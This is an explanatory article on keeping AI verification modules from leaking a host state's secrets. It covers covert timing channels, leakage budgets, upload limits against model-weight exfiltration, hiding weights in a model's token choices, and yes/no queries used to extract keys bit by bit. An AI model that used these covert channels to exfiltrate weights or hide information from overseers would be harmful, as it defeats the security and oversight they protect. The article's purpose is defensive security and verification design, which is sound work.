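# Keeping a jointly inspected AI verification module from leaking the host's secrets

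## What the module can see and why the host fears it

An AI verification module is a device that one state lets a rival attach to its AI hardware, so that the rival can check whether the state is keeping an agreement about AI. The case for such devices borrows from arms control. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same, and they survey ways to find out. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices in that survey. Even a finished device would face the problem that evidence of compliance lies in the same memory and on the same cables as some of a state's most valuable secrets, so a device that can read the evidence can usually read the secrets too.

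Suppose two rival states agree not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computing, and not to run any model that is missing from a shared list. One of them, the host, declares a data centre with a hundred thousand AI chips. It owns the hardware and has secrets there to protect. The other state, the inspector, wants proof that the data centre follows the rules, but would also like to learn the secrets. Much of the literature calls the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier". The inspector relies on a module inside the data centre for its evidence, and the host does not trust that module. In a real agreement, each state would presumably be host at home and inspector abroad, so any capability it removed from the module to protect its own secrets would also be unavailable when it inspected its rival.

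Baker and colleagues describe less intrusive sensors, such as power meters, which reveal less and have wider margins of error. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that totals are not enough. An inspector can learn little from the sum of all computing about which model ran, or for what purpose. In Cankaya's view, the hardest violation to catch is a host secretly putting an approved model to a forbidden use, and catching it requires a machine to go through what users asked and what the model answered. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model, which brings the module very close to the host's secrets.

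### In the enclosure or on the cable

One form of module is a small processor that shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls it a guarantee processor. It sits between the chip and the rest of the world, with access to all data and instructions going in or out and to part of the chip's internal state. It checks these against an agreed rule, and may send out only a signed certificate that the chip's owner followed the rule.

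According to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a guarantee processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory, log the instructions the chip receives, follow the traffic between chips, read the chip's operation counters and measure power. In the design they favour, the "interlock", the processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the chip. They put the data rates on such paths for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 3 terabytes a second to and from its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second over its links to neighbouring chips and 128 gigabytes a second towards the wider network. The guarantee processor would also run the exchange of encryption keys between chips, so it would have access to the keys as well as the traffic.

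Two further features ought to worry the host. First, some versions of the guarantee processor can stop the chip from working, so the module could be used for sabotage. Second, the processor's software changes after the host has examined it at installation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might require an update about every three months, so it would be running different software a year later, although only parties named in advance could approve an update.

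The other form of module is a network tap, a device on the data centre's cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put one on every line between the data centre and the outside world. The tap sits just behind the gateway that decrypts customers' requests, where requests and answers pass in plain text. It sends the inspector only a hash of this traffic, a short fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing it. The host stores the data. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the host has to feed the corresponding data into an isolated set of computers, which in Cankaya's design is on the host's site and lets only a verdict out. If the data do not match the hash, the host fails the check.

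Cankaya lists other traffic that passes such a tap besides requests and answers: engineers' remote logins, incoming files, commands that distribute work among machines, and the traffic of other companies renting space on the same hardware. Baker and colleagues consider taps deeper inside, on the cables between servers or even between single chips. A tap there would fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to either keep only random samples or process the data as they pass. If the host encrypts this traffic, the tap's records are useless unless the host discloses the keys, even if only to chips it supervises.

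A guarantee processor exposes the host's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, more than a tap at the edge of the data centre does. The weights are in the memory next to the processor for as long as the model runs, but they pass the tap only when somebody moves them in or out.

### What there is to steal

The weights are the obvious target, because whoever copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and training data can run to terabytes as well. The code for training and running models is far smaller, and it reaches the chip as instructions and the data centre as files. Users' requests are individually short, but they may contain the business of companies and ministries that never agreed to any inspection. The model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its parts, would fit on a few pages. Petrie and Aarne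 list checks on the architecture among the uses of memory access, and a device that can perform those checks has access to the architecture itself.

Other secrets are tiny. A modern encryption key has 256 bits, roughly sixty billion times fewer than the weights in the example above. If the inspector's spies have already intercepted an encrypted copy of the weights, the key gives them the weights themselves. The amount and timing of the host's computing take only a few digits to write down, and a rival may be able to infer from them that a new model is on the way. Petrie and colleagues treat even this as worth hiding, so their certificate would state that training stayed below some limit without giving the actual figure.

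So a low-bandwidth link to the outside protects these secrets unevenly, because one that would take centuries to leak a model might leak a key in an afternoon.

### An authentic report with nothing else in it

The inspector must know that a report is authentic, meaning that it came from the module, that the module measured the real hardware, and that nobody edited the result on the way. The host must know that the report contains the agreed result and nothing else. Either requirement would be easy to meet alone. The inspector could build and seal the module itself, give it a secret signing key, and have it encrypt its reports. The host would be unable to forge those reports, but it would also be unable to read them. If the host instead built the module and rewrote every report before it left the building, it could control what was disclosed, but the inspector would have to rely on the host's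 word.

Cankaya and colleagues require that the host be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and that the inspector be unable to extract the host's proprietary information from the device. The host also needs confirmation that the hashes are the correct ones.

Even if the host reads every report, the module can still leak information through other features of its messages, such as their timing. For example, it could send a correct certificate every hour, a thousandth of a second early to signal a one and a thousandth late to signal a zero. This is a covert channel, a path that was not meant to carry information but does. To close it, the host has to interfere with the timing of the messages, but the inspector has good reason to object to the host handling them.

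Baker and colleagues warn that carelessly designed taps and sensors could hide espionage or sabotage functions. They propose that both states use the same simple, open design. The host would oversee manufacture, scan the devices, take a random sample apart, and physically limit what they can transmit. The inspector would use suppliers it trusts and put the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering. Baker and colleagues call these measures challenging, and specialists disagree about whether any such vetting could show that a processor is safe if a hostile state helped make it.

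### A spy who does not want to be caught

The host has to plan for a malicious inspector that wants its weights, code and training data. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government working with all its domestic companies and has the best offensive hacking in the world. The inspector's agents may have altered the module in the factory, in transit or during installation. They could get the secrets out through the fibre that carries the legitimate reports, through a physical signal that crosses the walls, or by corrupting the inspectors and guards.

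Perfect security against such an opponent is probably out of reach, so the proposals rely on a more modest idea from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) observed that their field had mostly studied opponents who follow the rules but try to learn from what they receive, and opponents who will do anything. They added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid exposure, and thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy. Their definition requires that if one party tries to cheat, the others detect it with probability at least ε, a deterrence factor greater than 0 and at most 1. Some cheating may still succeed, but the hope is that the risk of detection makes it not worth trying.

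Forbidden training on a large scale occupies thousands of chips for months and leaves many records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the host has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the misreporting.

The risk of being caught also deters the inspector from using the module to spy. The module sits on the host's premises, where the host can record every message and open any device in the agreed sample. Leaking something as large as the model weights would take repeated violations. If the host found a hidden transmitter, it could show the module publicly as evidence. The inspector would then stand to lose its reputation and probably the agreement, which lets it monitor the host's data centres.

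The deterrent is weaker for theft than for cheating, though, as two versions of Aumann and Lindell's model show. In the weaker version, a cheat learns everything the other side wanted to hide and is caught with a set probability. In the stronger version, a cheat who is caught learns nothing. Let *q* be the chance of detection, *C* the spy's loss if exposed and *G* the value of the secret. A spy who keeps the secret even when caught is deterred only if *qC* exceeds *G*, while one who would lose it is deterred if *qC* exceeds (1 − *q*)*G*. If *q* is 0.9, the loss from exposure must be more than about 1.1 times the value of the secret in the first case, but only 0.11 times in the second. Because the host can't undo the copying of its weights, it gets the stronger version only if it can block a message before it leaves. An alarm afterwards gives it the weaker one.

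Deterrence also requires *q* to be above zero. If a leak leaves no trace, because it uses an unmonitored path or is hidden in a message that looks correct, no penalty, however large, will deter it. Sampling also does little against a spy who needs only one key and so has to succeed only once.

Cankaya concedes other weak points. The inspector's engineers can build a replica of the installation at home, rehearse attacks in secret and use only the reliable ones, although they would still have to beat every layer of defence at once. An accused inspector can also plead malfunction, because a mismatched hash may come from an attack or from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and a host that treats every fault as espionage will soon destroy the agreement. A seal that only shows tampering is also no defence against a state that has already decided to abandon the agreement and no longer minds exposure.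 Petrie and Aarne call such a state an overt adversary.

### Backdoors and "NATO spies"

States already react this way to hardware from rivals. On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that the company sells to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that others could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and that it demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, CTV News reported. The alleged functions were tracking and shut-off rather than copying weights, but Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) gives the data security of Chinese users as the regulator's aim. It also mentions that some American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. Petrie and colleagues propose location checks as one use of the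 guarantee processor, so China's objections covered a function that the other side regards as verification. China objected even though the H20 was an ordinary commercial product whose maker denied building in any such access, which a verification module would have by design.

The nuclear test ban talks that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1958 show how such a fear can shape a treaty. The Americans insisted on inspections on Soviet soil, which a negotiator recalled in an ADST oral history (2016) as following up suspicious seismograph readings. According to the chronology in Time, the Soviets proposed three inspections in 1960, when the Americans had suggested twenty, and withdrew the idea in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven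 a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than two or three.

The Harvard Crimson argued that March that the gap between three and seven inspections could make no real difference to either country, but the two governments never closed it. The 1963 treaty went ahead because, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, the negotiators left out underground tests and so no longer needed inspections on the ground. Those inspections would have been occasional visits by people whom the host could have escorted from the airport and back, whereas a module stays in the data centre all year.

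## How much a narrow output can leak

The host may never be sure what happens inside the module, but it can limit what comes out. If the module sends one report a day, and that report is either "pass" or "fail", the inspector learns at most one bit a day, even if the module has read every weight in the data centre. In general, a report that can take *N* distinguishable forms leaks at most log₂ *N* bits. A report with four possible forms can leak two bits, and 100 characters of free text from a 64-character alphabet can leak 600.

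The limits on how much successive reports can leak add up. If one report can take *N*₁ forms and the next *N*₂, the pair can take *N*₁ × *N*₂, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A year of daily one-bit verdicts therefore leaks at most 365 bits, whatever software the module runs.

The host has to count every outcome that the inspector can tell apart. If the module can also report a fault or send nothing, there are four outcomes instead of two, and the yearly limit doubles to 730 bits. The timing of a report and the exact digits of its signature can carry more information, so the bound holds only if the host fixes them or includes them in *N*.

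An honest module leaks much less than this. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) show that if a secret fully determines a program's output, the average number of bits leaked equals the output's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A year of "pass" results is almost entirely predictable, so it leaks very little. A module that encodes a key in its daily results sends "pass" and "fail" about equally often, so it leaks a full bit every day.

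### The chance of a lucky guess

Averages can mislead the host, though. Suppose half of its machines use a factory key that the inspector knows, and the other half use random 256-bit keys. The entropy of a machine's key is about 129 bits, which sounds safe, but a spy who tries the factory key gets into half the machines.

Min-entropy is a measure of secrecy that accounts for this danger. Lecture slides from Boston University define it as log₂(1/*V*), where *V* is the chance that a spy guesses the whole secret on the first try. A random 256-bit key has a min-entropy of 256 bits, while the key in the example has one bit. A report's min-entropy leakage is how much it lowers the min-entropy, which equals the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the report raises *V*.

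The log₂ *N* bound holds for this measure too. For any one form of the report, the chance that the module sends it and the spy's best guess is then right cannot exceed *V*, because the spy could have made the same guess without a report. Over all *N* forms, these chances add up to at most *N* × *V*. A one-bit report can therefore at most double the spy's chance of guessing right. Doubling is harmless for a random key, but it makes the spy certain if the secret is whether the host has begun training a new model and the spy initially thought both answers equally likely.

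Min-entropy also distinguishes between leaks that have the same average size. Suppose one module sends the complete 256-bit key one time in eight and nothing useful otherwise, while another always sends the first 32 bits. Both leak 32 bits on average, but the first gives a spy a one-in-eight chance of getting the whole key, whereas the second leaves 224 bits to guess. The host can avoid being misled by the average by counting the different messages each module could send. The first module needs at least 2²⁵⁶ messages, so its bound is 256 bits, while the second has a bound of 32.

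### Weights and keys

A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each contains 560 billion bits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) calculates that such a model would take over three years to leak at 5 kilobits a second. At one bit a day, it would take about 1.5 billion years. A 256-bit key would leak in 256 days at one bit a day, or in about a twentieth of a second at 5 kilobits a second.

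The secret weights can be much smaller than a full model. A company can specialize a public model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it keeps private. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical adapter size of 10 to 200 megabytes. If the host's secret is such an adapter, the spy needs to leak only the adapter, because the rest of the model is free to download.

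| Rate of the leak | 256-bit key | 10-megabyte adapter | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kilobits a second | 0.05 seconds | 4.4 hours | 3.5 years |
| 1 bit a second | 4.3 minutes | 2.5 years | 18,000 years |
| 1 bit an hour | 11 days | 9,100 years | 64 million years |
| 1 bit a day | 256 days | 220,000 years | 1.5 billion years |

MIRI recommends tolerating a few kilobits a second of covert traffic because this makes the defences much cheaper. The recommendation addresses a host that smuggles data past the inspector's taps to do forbidden work, for which that rate is nearly useless. But the rate is too high for a host guarding keys, since 5 kilobits a second could leak nearly twenty keys every second.

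A bandwidth limit thus protects weights well but protects small secrets, such as encryption keys, badly. If the inspector already holds an encrypted copy of the weights, a one-bit daily verdict could leak the 256-bit key in 256 days, whereas leaking the weights themselves would take 1.5 billion years. Changing the key protects only copies made afterward, and the module can go on leaking the old key for as long as it stores it. The host would do better to keep the keys for stored and transmitted weights out of the module's reach, which is difficult if the module is a guarantee processor that manages the chips' keys.

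A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter of the 70-billion-parameter model in 4 bits instead of 8 loses some accuracy but halves the time, to about 1.8 years at 5 kilobits a second. If someone found a way to compress the weights a hundredfold, leaking the model would take 13 days at that rate, but still 15 million years if the only output were a one-bit verdict each day. Compression is therefore a concern mainly for hosts that allow kilobits of output a second.

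A random key can't be compressed, but the spy can save time at the end by guessing. After 200 days at one bit a day, only 56 bits are missing, which leaves about 72 quadrillion possible keys. With the encrypted file, he could test them all in about twenty hours at a trillion tests a second.

### Upload limits at AI companies

Companies have begun to use the size of their models' weights as a defence against theft. Ryan Greenblatt described the idea in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Even if hackers control every computer that runs a model, they can't copy it out faster than the building's outgoing cable allows. But the same cable has to carry answers to customers. Greenblatt expected that all the text a company's best model ever writes would be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and he looked for ways to shrink that text.

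Greenblatt's main proposal was to put a weaker model, one whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the cable. The strong model's answer would cross in a code that uses very few bits for words the weak model could predict. At best, he hoped for a tenth of a bit per token (a word or part of a word). He also suggested regularly reshuffling the strong model's internal parts, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes pieces stolen on different days hard to fit together. He gave the whole plan about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply stopping every theft short of a physical break-in, and a 60 per cent chance of being useful even without such a guarantee.

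*Text compression can help secure model weights* describes tests of this approach. It roughly estimates that a large provider sends out a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model also takes up about a terabyte, so with an upload limit alone, copying out the model would take about a day. Compressing real chatbot conversations with a language model shrank them to 18 per cent of their size, and adapters for particular subjects brought this down to 9 per cent, which would extend the time to about eleven days.

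In a more extreme version, a weak model attempts a problem, asks a strong model ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its answer, so only ten bits have to cross the cable. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier sets of problems and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. On most of the easier sets, the weak model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so the ten bits account for only part of the improvement. The result still matters to a host, because a few bits can be very useful to a recipient that already knows a lot and chooses its questions well.

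Anthropic has used upload limits since at least May 2025, when its *Activating ASL3 protections* called them "preliminary". The company can block a suspected theft when it detects unusual outbound traffic, and it hoped eventually to set the limits so low that thieves would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists these limits first among ten security controls, but claims only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The list gives no figure for the limit.

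Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, kept the limits on the list. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Both reports exclude state attackers with novel hacking methods from the threats the controls are meant to stop, but those are the attackers the host of a verification module has to worry about.

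A limit on the volume of output also doesn't restrict what that output contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers hackers who control the server that runs a model and hide the model's weights in its answers to customers, for instance by choosing between two equally suitable words. In the paper's design, a separate gateway logs every question and answer, along with the seed (the number from which the computer derives its "random" choices). An isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model then checks a random sample of the answers.

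Given the same question and seed, an honest server should choose almost exactly the same tokens each time. Small rounding differences leave more than one acceptable choice for about 2 per cent of tokens. The rest have only one acceptable choice, so they can leak no information (log₂ 1 = 0 bits). The checking machine passes the logged answer through the model once and scores each token by how likely an honest server's rounding would be to produce it. It doesn't generate the answer again, because a single different token would change everything after it.

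Rinberg and colleagues then apply the counting bound to each token. Where several tokens score well, the server can hide at most log base 2 of their number, in bits. A token that scores badly but is among the model's top eight candidates could carry up to three bits. If it ranks lower, they assume the server could have chosen any token in the vocabulary, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 130,000. The sum over all tokens is the most the answer could have leaked.

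The tests covered four open models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chats. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, the checks cut the amount of data a thief could hide to under 0.5 per cent of what it would otherwise be. A one-terabyte model that could be stolen in a day without the checks would take more than 200 days to steal with them.

The paper is inconsistent about false alarms. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or one in a hundred, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in ten thousand. If the rate is per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens would trigger about five false alarms at the higher rate, while roughly one in twenty such answers would trigger a false alarm at the lower rate. The prompts were ordinary, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much more an attacker could hide with prompts designed to produce many acceptable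 tokens.

### When the maker is the suspect

The counting bound also applies to a verification module, because it holds no matter who wrote the software, as long as the host controls the output channel. The host can also set a lower limit than an AI company can. The company has to allow enough traffic to serve its customers, but a module only needs to send its verdict, so the host can reduce the permitted traffic from a terabyte a day to a single bit.

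Checking answers carries over less well to a jointly inspected module. Rinberg and colleagues assume an honest checking machine, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, a secret random sample, and no leaks through timing or power use. A company can hope to provide all this, since it owns the building and wants only to protect itself. Between rivals, the inspector has no reason to trust the host's logs or checking machine, and each side will object if the other chooses the sample. The company can also compare answers with those from a trusted copy of its own model. A host can do the same for the module only if both sides have agreed on the software and the host can run it separately.

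Slowing a leak also helps the host less than it helps a company protecting a model. A company that notices a leak can disconnect the server at once, but if the host disconnects the module, it also cuts off the inspector's evidence, which from outside looks the same as hiding a violation. A company can also hope that a model stolen over several years will be out of date by the time the thieves have all of it, but a stolen key stays useful for as long as somebody keeps a valuable file that it opens.

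### Writing a leakage budget

The two sides could write a leakage budget into their agreement, setting the most bits the host will allow to reach the inspector over a stated period. The period matters as much as the number of bits. An allowance of 365 bits a year would let the module send a whole key on the first day. If the limit were one bit a day and unused bits didn't carry over, sending the key would take most of a year, which would give the host time to notice that something is wrong.

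Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, show that a coarse measurement can still be useful to an inspector. They tested a cap on traffic between machines, which is meant to prevent large training runs but allow a model to answer users. In their tests, training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second, while answering users produced less than 1 megabyte a second. Their monitor could tell the two apart by taking a reading every 15 seconds and averaging over five minutes. But at 1 megabyte a second, sending a 256-bit key takes only 32 millionths of a second, so a five-minute average would not reveal it.

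The budget has to cover the whole site. If each of a hundred thousand chips had its own module and each module sent one bit a day, the inspector could receive 100,000 bits a day, enough for 390 keys. The host would therefore want a single combined verdict, and a total for the module's lifetime, because leaks add up over the years.

The agreement has to list the permitted reports. Each should have a fixed length and be sent at a fixed time, and the host should block anything not on the list. If the inspector can tell a fault from a failed check, the host has to count the fault as a separate report.

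The agreement needs a separate allowance for errors, since equipment breaks down and legitimate work sometimes looks like a violation. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, loading a model before answering users exceeded the limit. Limiting the number of errors can also greatly reduce how much the module can leak. Suppose the module sends a daily verdict of "pass" or "not pass", and the agreement allows two days a year without a pass. A third ends the automatic reports for that year and brings in human inspectors. One possible year has no bad days, 365 have one, 66,430 have two and 8,038,030 have three. These roughly 8.1 million possible years can carry 23 bits, whereas unrestricted verdicts could carry 365. At 23 bits a year, leaking a 256-bit key would take eleven years.

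Even so, 23 bits are more than enough to reveal the size of the host's next model or the date its training will end. No workable budget is small enough to protect secrets like these, so the host has to keep them out of the module's reach or accept that they may leak.

The host should count the output itself, at the last point before the cable leaves its control, because it has the most to lose from a wrong count. Greenblatt suggests using several independent counters, some made in different factories from the usual equipment, and a cable that physically cannot carry data faster than a set rate, so that the limit holds even if the counters fail. The inspector needs to keep the same count. Otherwise the host could falsely claim that the output limit had been reached just before an unfavorable verdict was due.

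## Computing yes-or-no compliance answers inside the module

A leakage budget limits how many bits leave the data centre, but the program inside the module determines what information they carry. In the arrangement that reveals least, a program that both sides have agreed on tests the evidence inside the module against an agreed rule. The module outputs one symbol and erases its working data. The inspector learns whether the host has complied without handling the evidence. Pass-or-fail devices for inspecting nuclear warheads work on the same principle.

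Negotiators first need a rule that a program can test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, a program can test "no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations" but not "no model may endanger international security". Baker and colleagues caution that even when a technical test is passed, it takes a separate analysis to determine whether the rule achieves its purpose.

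### Counting operations across many chips

A large training run occupies thousands of chips, so no single module can count all its operations. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way for the modules to count them together. Operators first switch every chip off and on, which clears its memory. Each module then generates a new session number, sets its count to zero and starts counting its own chip's operations, for instance by reading the chip's performance counters or estimating them from its power use.

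Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the module puts its whole log in front of the data. The log has one line for each chip whose work could have influenced the data, giving that chip's count. The receiving module adds any lines its own log lacks, and if both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

Giving each chip its own line in the log prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. With a single running total, A would add the 3,000 it receives from B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With one line for each chip, the sum is 3,000. A log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

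The host could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model and feeding it back in later as if it were fresh data. The modules therefore log a hash of any data that enter from outside, and the data can't be used until an auditor vouches for them or a holding period ends. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations and outside data are held for three months, Petrie and Aarne calculate that a host would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting ten times.

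In their sketch, data leaving the cluster can carry a signed certificate containing the detailed log, so that anyone who later combines several outputs can add up the operations correctly. But the certificate would also show the inspector how many chips took part and how much each one did. A host that wants to reveal only whether it complied has to keep the logs inside. One module can add up the logged operations, compare the total with the limit and send out "pass" or "fail", so the output is one bit instead of 30 megabytes.

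Erasing the logs afterwards prevents anyone from using them later to answer new questions about the host's secrets. But Petrie and Aarne want modules with enough storage for months of logs. They suggest running improved checks over old records, so that a host that fools the current software could still be caught by a later version. Since stored logs could also reveal the host's secrets, the two sides would have to negotiate how long to keep them.

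Cankaya proposes having isolated computers on the host's site, rather than the module, compute the answer, but a question whose answer could leak the host's secrets is just as dangerous wherever the answer is computed.

### Finding a number by asking yes or no

Truthful answers from an honest module also leak information. Suppose the inspector knows that a training run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, and may choose a new threshold for every report. The host wants to hide the true total, 3 × 10²⁶. Each time, the inspector picks the threshold that halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale.

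| Threshold (× 10²⁶ operations) | Module's answer | Range left (× 10²⁶ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | above | 1.00 to 10 |
| 3.16 | below | 1.00 to 3.16 |
| 1.78 | above | 1.78 to 3.16 |
| 2.37 | above | 2.37 to 3.16 |
| 2.74 | above | 2.74 to 3.16 |
| 2.94 | above | 2.94 to 3.16 |
| 3.05 | below | 2.94 to 3.05 |

After seven answers, the ends of the range are less than 4 per cent apart. The module has leaked only seven bits, each a correct answer to a compliance question. If the threshold had stayed at 10²⁶, the inspector would have learned no more from seven answers than from one.

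Even with a fixed threshold, the date on which the answer changes can reveal how many chips the host is using. For example, a treaty might allow runs above 10²⁶ operations as long as the host declares them, and the module might report every day whether the current run has passed that mark. If the inspector infers from satellite pictures of the cooling plant that the run began on 1 March, and the answer changes on 10 April, then the host has performed 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days. Assuming each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run uses about 72,000 chips. If the module reported only on the first of each month, the inspector could only narrow the number to between about 47,000 and 93,000.

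### Hostile questions and what it costs to stop them

An inspector who can write the module's program can ask yes-or-no questions about any data the module can access. The inspector could read the weights by asking whether the first bit is a one, then the second, and so on. At one bit a day this would take far too long to matter, as the log₂ *N* bound guarantees, but smaller secrets take fewer answers. Ten answers are enough to identify one of 1,024 possible architectures, and one answer can reveal whether the host's intelligence service is using the data centre.

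It may be hard to tell a hostile question from a legitimate one. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists checks that a programmable module might perform, including verifying that certain types of training data are absent and that the host did or did not use certain architectures or training methods. Asking whether the host uses a particular architecture is legitimate if the treaty bans that architecture, but it is espionage if the treaty doesn't mention it.

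The surest remedy is to fix the questions and their thresholds permanently in the treaty, but advances in AI can make the thresholds outdated. Daley (2026) notes in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* that more efficient algorithms change the relationship between computing and capability, so a training run below an old limit may produce a model the limit was meant to prevent.

Some fixed questions may stay useful longer than a count. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a property called compartmentalization. It argues that answering users naturally has this property, that frontier training necessarily lacks it, and that even specially designed training algorithms could not pass the proposed checks. If that is right, the inspector could ask whether a data centre's work is compartmentalized, and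 there would be no obvious number to search for.

If the questions have to change, both sides can insist on signing each new program. Petrie and Aarne describe modules that accept an update only with valid signatures from *k* out of *n* named parties. With two parties and *k* = 2, the host can veto any question, but it can also veto an update that closes a loophole it is using. Signing protects the host only if its engineers have understood every line they approved.

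Petrie and Aarne suggest that small changes might need fewer signatures than large ones. New software might need a supermajority, for example, while moving a parameter within an agreed range might need only a smaller majority. If there are many signatories, the host's signature might then not be necessary. For the host, this is the wrong place to require fewer signatures, because the limit on operations is such a parameter, and the threshold search requires only permission to move it.

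A cap on queries limits how much information leaks, whatever the questions are. But an inspector with good grounds for suspicion may have used up the year's questions by the time the most important one arises. Longer reporting periods also reduce the number of answers and make the dates less precise, but they delay detection. At the speed assumed above, a hundred thousand chips perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so a quarterly report could arrive two months after a forbidden run had finished.

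The module could also add noise to its answers. If it gives the wrong answer at random one time in ten, its answer to a question where yes and no are equally likely carries only about half a bit. But it then falsely accuses an honest host in one report out of ten, and an inspector who can ask the same question five times and take the majority answer will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

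It would be better to add the noise to the limit, for example by shifting it up or down by a random amount of at most 5 per cent. A host well below the limit would always pass, and a threshold search could determine the total only to within about 5 per cent. The module has to keep the same shift for the whole run, or the inspector can average it out. The inspector has to tolerate small excesses over the limit.

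### A fixed circuit or a programmable processor

The host could avoid most hostile questions by accepting only a fixed-function module, such as a circuit that counts operations, compares the total with a limit set at the factory and does nothing else. The host's engineers could study a sample of these circuits once instead of reviewing new software every few months. But correcting a mistake in the circuit or adapting it to a new treaty would mean replacing it in every enclosure.

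Petrie and Aarne favour a programmable processor because both AI and the rules for it are changing quickly. They consider making part of the logic unchangeable to guarantee that certain updates never happen, but point out that nobody could patch a security flaw in a permanent fallback version without the users' cooperation.

Complicated rules also strain the hardware. To check whether a model was trained by reinforcement learning, for example, the modules would log every operation, at an estimated 10 kilobytes a second for each chip. A hundred thousand chips would produce a gigabyte a second, too much for each module to keep a copy, so the modules would have to split the analysis.

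A compromise would be to fix the output limit in hardware and leave only the test programmable. A simple circuit can't block a test designed to extract secrets, but it can limit the test's output to one symbol per reporting period.

### Rules that need judgement

A treaty may contain rules that can't be checked by counting, such as a ban on software for designing weapons. Someone has to read the host's code and judge whether it complies. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses an AI auditor for this. Rowstron works at ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned Petrie and Aarne's study.

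The auditor is a language-model agent inside a trusted execution environment. This is a walled-off part of a processor that is meant to keep its memory secret and can certify which program it is running. Another AI agent, acting for the inspector, breaks a broad question into true-or-false ones. To answer them, the auditor can list, search and read the host's files, up to a set number of times per question (50 in Rowstron's example). It may return only True, False, Unsure or Error, and a simple filter blocks anything else. The auditor's reasoning goes into a log that only the host can decrypt, so the inspector never receives an explanation.

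Before the audit, the host hashes every file, and the auditor stops if a file no longer matches its hash. The host and the auditor also sign a running hash of everything that passes between them, so the host can't later deny what it showed.

Rowstron recognises that an inspector could use the auditor as a "Boolean oracle" and ask for a secret key bit by bit. He therefore caps questions at about 40 a session. With four possible answers to each, a session leaks at most 80 bits, which he considers too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key. But four sessions could leak up to 320 bits, so the host needs a lifetime limit here too.

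He tested the system on 21 computer science papers with public code, treating the code as if it were secret. Each audit covered five broad questions, took 20 to 85 minutes, and used 23 to 54 true-or-false questions. A cap of 40 true-or-false questions per audit would have cut seven audits short, a third of the total.

Two of the broad questions were whether the code implements what the paper describes and whether there is good evidence that the paper's results came from it. Of the 42 answers, 37 were yes, and when Rowstron checked the five no answers, they seemed correct. He then gave the inspector's agent a randomly chosen wrong paper for each set of code, and all 42 answers were no. When he audited his own unfinished work, the system detected that his draft described a limit on questions that he had not yet programmed.

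The other three questions, which were more subjective, asked whether the code seemed complete and tested, how good it was, and whether it implemented its cryptography correctly. The answers should not depend on which paper the inspector holds, yet 18 of the 63 changed when the paper did. Rowstron's figure of under 20 per cent is right only if the total includes the first two questions. It would be unwise for a state to let a treaty depend on a single answer of this kind.

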